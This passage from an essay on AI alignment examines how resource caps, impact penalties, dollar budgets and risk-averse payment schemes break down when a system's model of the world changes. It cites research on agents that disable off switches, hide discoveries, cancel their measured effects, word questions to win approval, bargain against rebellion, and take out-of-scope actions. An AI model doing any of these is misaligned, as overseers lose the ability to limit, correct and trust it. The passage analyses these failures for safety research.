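The opposite can also happen if the measure counts how many things an action affects. Once a model includes gravity, moving a spanner disturbs the whole planet. Every action then gets the maximum penalty, so the system chooses as if there were no penalty. Arbital warns that this could happen after a system with a simple model of cause and effect has behaved well throughout its training. As a remedy, it considers a distance between outcomes that works in any model the system might adopt, whether of atoms, quantum fields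 or chess moves, but it only supposes that such a distance exists and doesn't provide one.

Relative reachability refers to states instead of atoms, so its formula can be used with any physics that has states and actions. Its value, however, depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose a better model of the store distinguishes nine temperatures of the full jar, which the agent can switch between, but only one condition of the empty jar. Emptying the jar now removes access to 45 of 50 states instead of five of ten, so its penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the penalty for using three bars stays at 0.6. Using the solvent now carries a larger penalty than using the gold, though nothing in the store has changed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving important states more weight, perhaps based on human feedback, but people can't weight states that they don't know exist.

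Auxiliary goals have a similar weakness. The goal in the SafeLife experiment came from 100,000 steps of exploration, so nothing ensured that it would respond to a kind of cell the agent had never met. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to an assistant that is unsure which state it is in. This version compares the auxiliary goals' average scores under the assistant's beliefs before and after an action. Nayebi also ranks low impact above the task, but below obeying people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. His proofs don't require any particular auxiliary goals, but the goals must be defined on a set of possible states, and a new physics may replace that set.

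Even "doing nothing" can be a poor reference point. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. By the same reasoning, a system that runs a cold store could use up all the food without penalty, because the food would spoil if the system did nothing.

A discovery makes the stepwise baseline worse. Suppose a system switches on a reactor and learns a month later, from a better model of chemistry, that the reactor is poisoning a river. The old model didn't predict the poisoning, so the system got no penalty for causing it. In the new model, the poisoning continues if the system does nothing, which makes it part of the baseline. The system therefore gets no penalty for letting the poisoning continue, and might get one for stopping it.

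### When a technology changes everyone's options

Cheap gold from mercury would make many goals easier for many people. AUP penalises gains as well as losses, so it would discourage an agent from building the reactor if the agent could foresee those gains. This is useful if the designer fears that the system will gain too much power, but AUP would also discourage a welcome invention. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of penalising every difference.

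Penalising only losses would let the invention through, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines this kind of penalty with the stepwise baseline. But the loss-only version of AUP failed one of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests. The agent disabled its own off switch, because staying on didn't reduce its ability to achieve anything.

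A discovery can also weaken AUP's penalty by increasing what the agent can do. In *Conservative Agency*, the agent's reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is the task reward, Q_i is the best score the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal scores 1 for each gold bar the agent could end up holding. With four bars in the store and no way to make more, using three changes the score from 4 to 1, and the fraction is 3/4. Once the agent could make another 396 bars, using three changes the score from 400 to 397, and the fraction is 3/400. The penalty for the same three bars has become 100 times smaller. An energy cap loosens in a similar way when each joule does more work.

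The denominator must also stay above zero, which the paper assumes. If no auxiliary goal means anything in the new model and every score is zero, the fraction becomes 0/0. Arbital describes an earlier proposal whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. According to Arbital, the resulting agent would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

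### Hiding an effect or cancelling it

An agent can also keep its measured impact low by cancelling its effects. Arbital's example is a system that cures cancer with as little impact as possible and then keeps the world's death rate where it would have been. Similarly, a system whose measure includes the price of gold could buy 50 tonnes and keep the price steady by persuading jewellers to buy less.

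Commenters on Armstrong's posts worried about much larger versions. One argued that a system penalised for changes to the whole world would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to push the world back towards the path it would otherwise have taken. Another replied that the system can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing scores 0, a penalty of at least 1 for such a plan rules it out. The arithmetic is correct, but the penalty applies only if the measure counts the nanotechnology as a large impact, and a measure based only on the final values of its chosen quantities might not.

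In the discussion of the paperclip experiment, a commenter suggested that the disciple might build its paperclip and then quietly take over the universe to stop anybody finding out. Armstrong answered that the penalty depends on the differences the AI itself can detect, and an AI that couldn't detect its own takeover couldn't plan one. The commenter thought the AI might still accept the difference if the measure gave it a small enough value. They disagree about whether anyone can set the strength of the penalty, μ, correctly. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the system does something useful, but warn that the first setting at which the system does anything could be dangerous. μ also has no natural unit, so a designer can't picture its size the way they can roughly picture 10 kilograms of copper.

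Two AI systems can each appear harmless by this kind of measure. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing that if either system would finish the job without the other, each can reason that its own work makes no difference. Together they could drain an aquifer while each recorded no impact. Measuring their combined impact would fix this case, if the designer knew about the second system.

### Goals that any physics could realise

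These difficulties might seem to come from writing goals at too low a level. People don't think of their goals as arrangements of particles, so perhaps designers should state goals in terms that could apply under any physics. For example, a rule could define a person by the computation that a brain carries out. New physics might then reveal other things that carry out the same computation, but the system would have no reason to stop recognising the people it had already identified.

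This is probably the best general answer to reference failure. It extends Demski and Garrabrant's point about tables and chairs. It also explains why reachability, which needs only states and actions, survives a change of physics better than a count of atoms. But a high-level theory can break down when the physics beneath it is wrong. Classical physics implied that a hot object would radiate infinite power, mostly at very short wavelengths. Quantum theory removed the infinity. An agent that valued such radiation without limit could keep pursuing it after learning quantum theory, because even a tiny chance that the old theory was right would give the pursuit infinite expected value.

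If a system could achieve a goal under any physics, it can also achieve it in unexpected ways. A system that learns about paperclips in a workshop where everything is metal may define them by shape alone, and later make them out of ice. A system told to keep 500 tonnes of "whatever serves as a reserve" instead of gold might keep only entries in a ledger, as long as people accepted them. A system can also meet limits on a material's effects in unexpected ways.

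The reply works better when the high-level terms describe people's circumstances instead of amounts of material. A designer could require that everyone in the valley can drink from the river and farm the land as they did before. Like the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention, that rule doesn't depend on a list of materials, and the system should be able to identify rivers and farms in any model good enough for planning. But a rule that mentions only water and land leaves the system free to spoil the air.

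## Would money, or diminishing value for extra resources, make a sturdier unit?

A limit in dollars needs no list of rivers, fields or metals, because it covers whatever people buy and sell. The budget that soreff proposed on LessWrong included a ban on using up anything with a market value of more than $1,000. If the $1,000 is read as a total, the ban covers mercury and aluminium as well as gold and copper.

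A limit set in money also accounts for some substitution between resources. In the earlier example, a system makes √(xy) units of product from x units of copper and y of aluminium, and each metal costs $1 a unit. A cap on copper alone didn't limit its output, because it could buy more aluminium. A cap of $200 on both metals together limits output to at most 100 units, whatever the mix. If copper becomes scarce and its price quadruples, the same $200 makes at most 50 units, so the limit tightens without the designer changing it.

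But if a better smelting process cuts the price of aluminium to $0.25 a unit, the system can spend its $200 on 100 units of copper and 400 of aluminium and make 200 units of product. At the earlier damage figures of 1 per unit of copper and 0.5 per unit of aluminium, total damage rises from 150 to 300. The exchange rate between dollars and physical resources can therefore change, just as a joule's can.

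### What $1,000 fails to count

Things have prices only when people trade them. The air over a valley, the patience of people who answer messages and a favour from a stranger all cost nothing, so a system can use any amount of them without spending any of its $1,000. Soreff's wording is a little stronger than a limit on spending because it also covers stolen steel, which has a market value even though the thief pays nothing. It still doesn't cover clean air, which usually has no market value.

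Where a market does exist, the price is what people pay for one more unit, which can be far less than the last remaining units are worth to them. If water costs $1 a cubic metre, $1,000 buys enough to give each of 300 villagers 100 litres a day for about a month. A system that pumped that much from the village's only well during a drought could still be within a $1,000 cap.

A dollar cap also needs a rule for what counts as spending. Suppose the cap applies to net spending, and each week the system buys $1,000 worth of steel and sells the brackets it makes from it for $1,100. It never uses up its budget, but it uses $52,000 worth of steel in a year.

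### Prices that the system can move or outrun

If the cap uses current prices, the system can acquire more whenever the things it needs get cheaper. With $1,000 it can barely affect the world price of copper, but it could persuade the only seller of a used lathe to lower the price, or buy from a company it controls at a price it sets. A larger system could affect prices more. About 1,100 reactors like the one Rutkowski and colleagues simulated would match the gold output of the world's mines in 2024, and gold would presumably become much cheaper. Each dollar of the cap would then allow more gold. That is reasonable if the designer wanted to protect scarce things, but not if she wanted to keep the system small.

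A price also reflects only what buyers and sellers know. In the nineteenth century people bought uranium compounds mainly to colour glass and pottery. Anyone who had secretly worked out how to build a reactor could have bought uranium at the price of a pigment. Fission of the uranium-235 in one kilogram of natural uranium releases as much energy as burning more than 12 tonnes of petrol. The price would have risen once other people understood what uranium could do, so a system under a dollar cap has a reason to keep its discoveries secret.

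The designer could fix prices at their levels on a particular date, so that the system can't move them. That would give her a list of materials with fixed weights, much like Kigali's list of gases, but the list would omit anything that nobody sold on that date. Or she could charge for each material at the price it would fetch if everyone knew what the system knows, but only the system could estimate that price.

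A dollar cap probably works best for a system that buys ordinary goods, for a few weeks at a time, in markets much bigger than itself. In that setting, the cap can limit purchases that a cap in kilograms or joules would miss.

### Making each extra dollar worth less

A cap limits how much a system can acquire but doesn't weaken its preference for more. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) argues that companies should try to change that preference by training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra unit matters less to the system than the last. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

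They worry about an AI that ends up with goals its developers didn't intend and considers rebelling. If it values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the whole universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it cooperative. If extra resources soon stop mattering to it, a small wage could be enough.

They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which has the utility function

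u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's net worth plus the present value of its future payments. In their main example α is 0.01 per dollar. Then $100 has a utility of 0.63, $500 has 0.993 and $1,000 has 0.99995, and no fortune, however large, has more than 1.

To find the payment, suppose rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning an enormous fortune and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. Its expected utility is about 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it expects people to pay the promised x dollars with a probability of 51 per cent, and otherwise gets nothing. Cooperation is better for it when

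0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, so e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51, so x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.18.

Thornley and MacAskill round this up to about $394. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that is worth about 10 cents a day. In general, x must exceed (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)), where p is the chance of payment and q is the chance of successful rebellion. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, about $81 is enough.

The proposal gives the AI less motive for risky attempts to seize resources, but it doesn't limit how much the system uses. A CARA agent still prefers more to less, so it will take extra resources whenever it can do so safely and without giving anything up. The function also concerns the AI's own wealth, so an AI that ran a workshop could be very cautious with its wages and still use its employer's steel extravagantly.

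### The same payment in GPU-hours

The coefficient α has a unit. It is 0.01 *per dollar*, so a designer who pays the AI in computing time needs a coefficient per GPU-hour (an hour's use of one of the chips that run AI models). If a GPU-hour costs $2, the matching coefficient is 0.02 per hour. The payment is then 50 × ln 51, or about 197 hours, which is worth the same $393.

Suppose the price then falls to $0.02. An agent that keeps its coefficient per hour will still cooperate for 197 hours, now worth $3.93. An agent that keeps its coefficient per dollar will still need $393, which now buys about 19,700 hours. The two agents made identical choices while the price was $2, so training at that price couldn't have shown which of them the developer had.

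A payment of $3.93 is small, but it comes with another danger. Thornley and MacAskill warn that a system with too high an α would rather steal a small sum with near certainty than cooperate for a larger, less certain one. Their example is a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 against a 51 per cent chance of earning $394. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI cooperates. After the price fall, the agent that counts in hours behaves as if α were 1 per dollar. It steals $10 worth of computing time, because stealing has an expected utility of almost 0.99 and cooperating has only 0.51.

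Constant relative risk aversion avoids this dependence on the unit. Its utility function is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1. Multiplying every amount by k multiplies the utility by a positive constant, or adds a constant when γ = 1, so the agent's choices stay the same. For γ = 2 the utility is −1/w. If the AI has savings of w₀ that it keeps whatever happens, it cooperates when

0.51/(w₀ + x) < 0.01/w₀,

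which means that the payment must exceed 50 times its savings. The table gives the smallest sufficient payment, with the same chances of 50 and 51 per cent as before.

| The AI's savings and unit | CARA | Constant relative risk aversion, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100, counted in dollars | $393 | $5,000 |
| $100, counted in GPU-hours at $2 | $393 | $5,000 |
| $100, counted in GPU-hours at $0.02, with the old coefficient | $3.93 | $5,000 |
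| $1 million, counted in dollars | $393 | $50 million |

The last row contains one of the reasons why Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA. A CARA agent doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer. Trainers can also work out which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns, or whether it counts the wealth of its copies as its own. CARA utility always has an upper bound, without which a large enough prize could always tempt the AI to rebel. (Constant relative risk aversion also has an upper bound if γ is greater than 1, so this objection doesn't apply to the agent in the table.)

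They also argue that a sophisticated AI is less likely to reason its way out of CARA. Suppose an agent can choose between a hundred coin flips, each for $100 or nothing, and a certain $4,000. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the flips at about $3,800, so it takes the $4,000. It also takes a certain $40 over a single flip. The γ = 2 agent with savings of $100 makes the same choice for a single flip, but it prefers the hundred flips to $4,000, so it might start gambling once it noticed that it, or its copies, would face the same choice many times.

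Adding a fixed sum to an agent's wealth doesn't change its choices under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), and multiplying every amount by the same factor doesn't change them under constant relative risk aversion. Only a risk-neutral agent has both properties, and the proposal tries to avoid risk neutrality. A discovery usually multiplies what a unit of a resource can do, so a designer who worries mainly about discoveries has some reason to prefer constant relative risk aversion, which Thornley and MacAskill reject.

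### If the AI learns that resources can do more

Paying an AI in points, a score that its developer controls, would be cheaper than paying it in money or computing time. But Thornley and MacAskill recommend real resources, because an AI might be risk-averse in points and still want something like paperclips without limit. They conjecture that training an AI to be risk-averse in resources also changes what it ultimately wants, because resources are useful for almost any goal.

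To argue for this, they use the example of an AI that wants only paperclips and values each as much as the last. If it knows that each extra unit of resources makes one extra paperclip, and it picks the actions it thinks best, it must be risk-neutral in resources. Training it to be risk-averse must therefore change its values, its beliefs about what resources can do, or its rationality. They expect the change to be in its values, because an AI that was irrational or badly mistaken would perform poorly in the rest of its training.

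A discovery can make an AI's beliefs inaccurate even if they were accurate during training. Let f(w) be the number of paperclips that the AI believes w dollars can make, and v(n) the value it places on n paperclips. Successful training makes v(f(w)) behave like 1 − e^(−0.01w), but more than one pair of v and f does that, and a discovery affects the following two AIs very differently. One values each extra paperclip less than the last and believes that every dollar makes one. The other values all paperclips equally but believes that returns fall off so steeply that a few hundred dollars make nearly as many as a billion would.

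| What the AI values | What it believes | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra paperclip less than the last | A dollar makes 1 paperclip | $393 |
| Each extra paperclip less than the last | A dollar makes 100 paperclips | $3.93 |
| Each extra paperclip less than the last | It takes $100 to make 1 paperclip | $39,318 |
| All paperclips equally | Returns fall off steeply | $393 |
| All paperclips equally | Returns are constant | 98% of what rebellion would win |

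The AI in the last two rows seems safe until it learns of a process with constant returns. Such an AI is unlikely at a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, because few goods have returns that collapse within a few hundred dollars, and an AI with accurate beliefs would know this. But Thornley and MacAskill also consider a coefficient of 0.000001 per dollar, which raises the payment to about $3.9 million. Returns often diminish over millions of dollars when one input is scarce. An AI that wanted gold and knew only how to mine it could accurately believe that its returns diminish this way, then lose its risk aversion when it learned to make gold from mercury.

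A discovery can also raise the AI's chance of a successful rebellion. If that chance rises to 50.5 per cent, the payment needed in the original example rises to about $462, and at 51 per cent no payment is large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal fails for an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could then help people align the stronger ones.

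### Tests with dollars, GPU-hours and lives

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so its risk aversion would have to carry over from much smaller gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, by asking language models to choose between imaginary gambles. They made Qwen3-8B, a small model, risk-averse at low stakes, then measured how often it chose a safe "Cooperate" option when the stakes were astronomically high.

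Before training, the model cooperated about 2 per cent of the time. The rate rose to around 70 per cent after fine-tuning on worked answers, whether or not some of the questions had options that tied exactly. It reached 52 per cent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 per cent when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activations as it ran. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. The risk aversion carried over at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude, but the researchers do not consider it consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. According to the paper's workshop abstract, it also carried over partially from dollars to GPU-hours, lives saved and money for a user.

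In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach risk aversion as a character trait to two Qwen models (9 and 27 billion parameters) and two Gemma models (12 and 31 billion). They wrote 12 versions of a first-person description of a risk-averse agent, with α = 0.01 per dollar as the default, and used the same 12 for all four models. In each training run, a frozen copy of the model read one description and acted as a teacher. The model learned to answer as the teacher would, without seeing the description. The training prompts were 960 open-ended situations, such as personal finance and the allocation of research computing, and excluded the numerical menus used in the main tests.

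Three of those tests replaced the AI's own dollars with GPU-hours, lives saved or a user's money. Dhoot and colleagues used 200 situations for each, 50 at each of four levels of stakes. In the Gemma models, risk aversion carried over strongly to GPU-hours and more weakly to the other two. Character training did not consistently beat the older methods of Zhang and colleagues on these tests. It did better on the Qwen models when the form of the question changed, such as when the model had to act through a software tool. There the best Qwen models chose the target option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for the older methods. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more, an unintended effect.

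Weaker transfer is not always a failure. The descriptions told the models to follow a user's own attitude to risk when handling the user's money, so a model that became less cautious with that money may have learned its character correctly. Full transfer to decisions about lives would be alarming, because an agent with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 per life would rather save 500 people for certain than take a 99 per cent chance of saving a million.

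The result for GPU-hours is also less reassuring than it looks. The test's answer key uses a coefficient of 0.01 for GPU-hours, the same as for dollars, and the sample question that Dhoot and colleagues print gives no price for an hour. If an hour costs $0.02, a choice between 40 hours for certain and an even chance of 100 hours or nothing is a choice between $0.80 for certain and an even chance of $2 or nothing. An agent that kept its attitude to dollars would gamble, but an agent that reused the 0.01 coefficient for hours would take the 40 hours, which is the only correct choice under the answer key. Good transfer on this test therefore shows that a model applies a similar habit to a new unit, but not that it has kept the value of the resource constant.

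Both sets of experiments vary the unit and the stakes, but neither includes a discovery between training and testing that changes what a GPU-hour or a dollar can do. Researchers could test the effect of such a discovery by telling a trained model that a new process makes each GPU-hour do a hundred times as much work, then checking whether it changes its choices as its developers would want.

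## Should the system stop and ask when a limit becomes unclear?

Translations, impact measures and prices all let a system keep working after a discovery. A designer could instead tell it to stop and ask a person whenever its limit becomes unclear. Until somebody answers, the system may use inputs the limit doesn't name if the limit is an open list, but not if it is a closed list.

### A new fuel under each kind of list

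In the bracket workshop, an open list might cap steel at 10 kilograms and mains electricity at 10 megajoules, and ban petrol and uranium. A closed list might permit 10 kilograms of steel, 10 megajoules of mains electricity and as much cooling water as the press needs, and nothing else. The system then finds a cheap way to get energy by fusing hydrogen with boron, an element in some laundry powders.

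Neither list mentions boron. Under the open list, the system may therefore use as much as it can buy. Under the closed list it may not use any, and the workshop keeps making brackets with mains electricity. The designer loses a cheap source of power for a while, but she can add boron to the closed list once she knows what the process does, as the IAEA's Board can add materials to its definition.

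The two lists also differ when an entry no longer refers to anything. If nothing in the system's new model matches "mains electricity", the usage counted against the open list's cap is zero, so the cap limits nothing. Under the closed list, the system has no permitted source of power, so it stops. Stopping suits a bracket workshop, but not a system that runs a hospital's ventilators. Even an orderly shutdown of a furnace takes electricity and water, so the designer would need a separate allowance for shutting down, written in terms she expects to still apply if other entries no longer do.

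A closed list is also hard to keep short. The workshop's list omits air, so read literally, it forbids the system from using the air in the room. If the designer adds air without limiting the quantity, because nobody runs out of it, a discovery could turn that entry into a loophole.

The entries on a closed list are resource terms too, so they can suffer both reference failure and proxy failure. Cooling water is an example. About one in 6,400 of the hydrogen atoms in ordinary water is deuterium. If the system learned to fuse all the deuterium, a litre of water would yield roughly 10 gigajoules, a thousand times the electricity allowance of 10 megajoules. To keep the fusion energy to that amount, the designer would have had to cap the water at about a millilitre. Rewording the entry as "water for cooling" may not help, because the system could cool the press with the water first and fuse its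 deuterium afterwards, and the designer never decided whether that counts.

People who use AI coding agents mostly rely on short, open lists of limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to infer its scope from context. Removing the prompt's declaration of consent raised the rate of out-of-scope actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every base model tested in the comparison.

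### Reading the written limit as evidence

Before a system can ask about an unclear limit, it has to notice that the limit is unclear. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the system should treat the goal a designer wrote as evidence about the goal she intended. The paper assumes that the better the behaviour a goal produces in the situations she had in mind, judged by her true standards, the more likely she is to write it.

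Let v be the weights in the written goal, such as a penalty for each kilogram of copper, and let w be a candidate for the weights she really intends. Let φ(v) list the average amount of everything relevant (brackets, copper and so on) that results when an agent plans with v in the designer's test setting. By the standard w, that outcome is worth w·φ(v), the weighted sum of those amounts. The assumption is then

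P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(v)),

where a larger β means a designer who makes fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ(u)) over every goal u that she could have written.

In the copper example, the designer penalises each unit of copper by 1 and doesn't mention aluminium. She may not mind aluminium, or she may think each unit of it does 0.5 units of damage, and the system starts by giving each possibility a probability of 50 per cent. If nobody could use aluminium in the test setting, both possibilities assign the same value to any given outcome there. She is equally likely to have written this goal in either case, so the probabilities stay at 50 per cent. The system therefore remains unsure about aluminium, whereas a literal agent would use it without penalty.

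The omission would be more informative if aluminium had been available during testing. Suppose the job took either 1 unit of copper or 4 units of aluminium, and the designer could have penalised copper alone or both metals. An agent penalised only for copper would use aluminium, and one penalised for both would use copper. With β = 2, a designer writes the copper-only goal 88 per cent of the time if she doesn't mind aluminium being used, and 12 per cent of the time if she does. A system given that goal could then be 88 per cent sure that she doesn't mind.

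Unlike a translation, this method can detect a possible proxy failure, because it flags aluminium as doubtful even though the meaning of "copper" is clear.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a robot entered lava in Lavaland, a gridworld in which the robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, which the written goal didn't penalise because the designer had never considered it. In the simplest version, where the robot could recognise lava as a separate terrain, a robot that took the goal literally could drive through the lava, but one that inferred a range of possible goals and planned for the worst of them reliably avoided it.

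In another version, the robot had two sets of sensors that agreed about every cell in training. At test time, one set identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The cautious robot went to the cell that both sets identified as the target. The sensors resemble the two ways of translating "keep at least one gold bar", which agreed in every case until the system learned to make gold.

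The hardest version gave the robot no labels for terrain, only 50 numbers for each cell. When the designer fitted her goal directly to those numbers, using samples of dirt, grass and target, the results were similar to the simplest version's. When she instead used a classifier that sorted every cell into one of the three known terrains, all the robots did worse, partly because the classifier was quite likely to label some of the lava as target. A system that has to assign a new fuel to one of its old categories would have the same problem.

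Lavaland is only a partial model of a change in physics, because the robot's sensors reported the same kinds of numbers before and after the lava appeared. The method also needs a candidate goal close to the true one. If the designer cares about the ozone layer and none of the candidates mentions it, the system will not register any uncertainty about refrigerants.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extended the method by having the system choose the set of written goals it learns from. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the written reward as a random approximation of an unknown true one. It assumes that, given the true reward, the written one is independent of the environment the agent acts in. This assumption fits discoveries in physics, because people can't adapt a limit to physics they don't yet know about.

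### The strictest reading and what it costs

A system that is unsure of its goal isn't necessarily cautious. If it maximises the average value over all the candidate goals, it acts exactly as if that average were its goal. The cautious robot in Lavaland instead chose the path with the best worst case, meaning the path ξ that maximises the smallest value of w·φ(ξ) over a sample of candidate goals w.

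For a resource limit, the equivalent is to require that every plan satisfy all plausible readings of the limit, so the system can't gain by searching for the loosest one.

The strictest-reading rule reduces output. In the earlier example, three readings of "steel" allowed 20, 60 and 200 brackets, so under this rule the system always makes 20. If it knew which reading was right, it would make Σ pᵢnᵢ brackets on average, where pᵢ is the probability that reading i is right and nᵢ is the number of brackets that reading allows.

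| Probabilities of the readings that allow 20, 60 and 200 brackets | Average output if the system knew the right reading | Output under the strictest reading | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 46 | 20 | 26 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 154 | 20 | 134 |
| 70%, 20%, 9.9%, and 0.1% for a reading that allows none | 45.8 | 0 | 45.8 |

The loss in each row is also the most that a correct answer from the designer could save, which gives a rough rule for when to ask. In the first row, the system should ask if interrupting her does less harm than losing 26 brackets. In the last row, a reading with a probability of one in a thousand shuts the workshop down, so the result depends heavily on which readings count as "plausible". The designer could tell the system to ignore readings with a probability below 1 per cent, but the system itself would usually estimate the probabilities.

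The rule can apply to a whole plan or to each part of it. Suppose a plan uses 8 kilograms of cast iron and 8 kilograms of a nickel alloy that the supplier sold as steel by mistake. The cast iron counts only if "steel" means any iron-based metal, and the alloy counts only if it means metal bought as steel. Under either reading, the plan as a whole uses 8 kilograms of steel, which is within the cap of 10. If the system takes the strictest reading for each metal separately, the total is 16 kilograms and the plan breaks the cap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared both versions and found the part-by-part one much more robust. They suspect this is because they used a limited sample of candidate goals, and this version needs only one candidate in the sample to penalise lava, whatever that candidate implies about other terrains.

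A worst-case rule also needs a fallback. If the designer gives staying put the same value under every candidate goal, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. In the researchers' comparison, a different reference point worked best, which makes the robot fall back on what it would have done in training. The workshop's system would then keep buying steel strip as before instead of stopping. A discovery changes the system's model and not the workshop, so the old routine will usually do no more damage than before. The exception is a discovery that the old routine was harmful all along.

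Worst-case planning also avoids good things, as its inventors acknowledge. The robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and the workshop wouldn't use a clean new fuel until somebody approved it.

### Who counts as the overseer?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. But the terms in a rule such as "get the programmers' approval before using anything unclear" can also stop referring to anything. In an example from Arbital, an agent's goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms, but the agent now finds only quantum fields. "Approval" is at least as difficult to define, since it could mean a keystroke, a signature or an informed decision.

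One option is to define approval as a signal, such as a particular message through a particular webcam. That definition doesn't mention atoms, but the agent would lose its overseers if somebody replaced the webcam, and anyone who controlled the signal could approve anything. Arbital also suggests identifying the programmers as the agents who caused the AI's code to exist. For a system that learned from internet text, a loose version of that definition might include millions of people.

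The regress is less serious if the system treats a missing overseer as a refusal, because it then stops when it can't find the programmers in its new model. Accepting the wrong overseer, such as an automated assistant that answers the engineer's messages, is more dangerous. A system that deals with people every day will probably keep a usable model of them whatever it learns about quantum fields. Staff changes and company takeovers therefore seem more likely than new physics to make it unclear who "the programmers" are.

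### What an overseer can judge

Even the right overseer may not understand what she is approving. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of robotic surgery that would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image. The dog's organs would all be normal, but its molecules would be mirror images of those in other living things, so it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. An owner who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules might ask whether the dog would be healthy but not whether it could eat. The same operation would not harm a diamond, so a general ban on making mirror images would be too broad for some tasks. It also wouldn't prevent other surprises of this kind.

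The system may also word its question to get a yes. It could ask "May we use recycled metal?" instead of "May we melt down 40 kilograms of car bodies under a 10-kilogram cap?" If any yes lets the plan go ahead, a system that maximises the number of brackets it makes will choose the wording most likely to get one.

The system gains nothing by asking the designer whether it may use recycled metal if it treats her answer only as evidence of what she meant by "steel". She would say yes under all three readings, so her answer doesn't change the 90 per cent chance that the car bodies break the limit. But this protection is only as good as the system's rule for interpreting her answers.

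Frequent questions could make the system useless. If it meets 50 unclear cases a day, and each takes ten minutes to explain and answer, the designer will spend more than eight hours on them. She will probably start to approve requests without reading them properly. It would help if one answer about car bodies settled every later case about them. However, the system would ask the most questions just after a major discovery, when she understood the discovery least.

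### Can a system learn which cases are clear?

If people can't judge plans that rely on new physics, perhaps a system could learn from the cases they can judge. The post sets two requirements for a method that does this automatically, starting from yes-or-no answers to easy questions. The method must never answer yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes. It must also correctly answer yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones, because a method that only memorised its examples would be no help. In the workshop, the question could be "Does this plan use less than 10 kilograms of steel?"

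The post argues that a method with both properties would be suspiciously powerful. Researchers could add each newly solved case to the examples and run the method again. The examples would never include a wrong "yes", and if the method could always solve another case, the process would stop only when the method answered every case correctly.

But some of those cases depend on what people care about. In the post's example, a paragliding event separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and an experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified the pilot in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A method that had seen only answers to easy factual questions would have had no information about those purposes. The post therefore concludes that no method can meet both requirements from a limited set of easy cases,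 though it states that it has no formal proof.

A method that stopped in time would not have to extend the concept that far. But according to the post, knowing when to stop also requires knowing what people value, since turning the diamond into its mirror image would do no harm, while doing the same to the dog would kill it.

One commenter objected that the system doesn't need to resolve ambiguous cases. If it can recognise easy cases, solve some hard but unambiguous ones and answer "ambiguous" to the rest, it can keep to plans that get a clear yes. It never has to decide whether a diamond is still in the vault after someone takes it apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it.

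This is a good reply for resource limits. The workshop doesn't need a ruling on every alloy as long as it has at least one clearly permitted way to make brackets. But the dog's owner would have called the surgery a clear success, so the system must be able to recognise ambiguity that its overseer can't see. The commenter conceded that a system might have no general test for such ambiguity.

Other commenters doubted that a method could run repeatedly without errors. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a wrong yes, the chance of adding none in a thousand steps is only about 37 per cent. One commenter proposed that the system's confidence should fall as it moves away from its examples, so that its own guesses never count as much as the original answers. Such a method might safely extend a limit a short way, which the post's argument doesn't rule out and which could be enough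 for a workshop.

### Do present models notice unclear limits and ask?

Several studies in 2026 tested language-model agents on unclear instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and created versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in 20,160 runs, using four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

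| Instructions | Agent finished the task | Agent kept to the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% |
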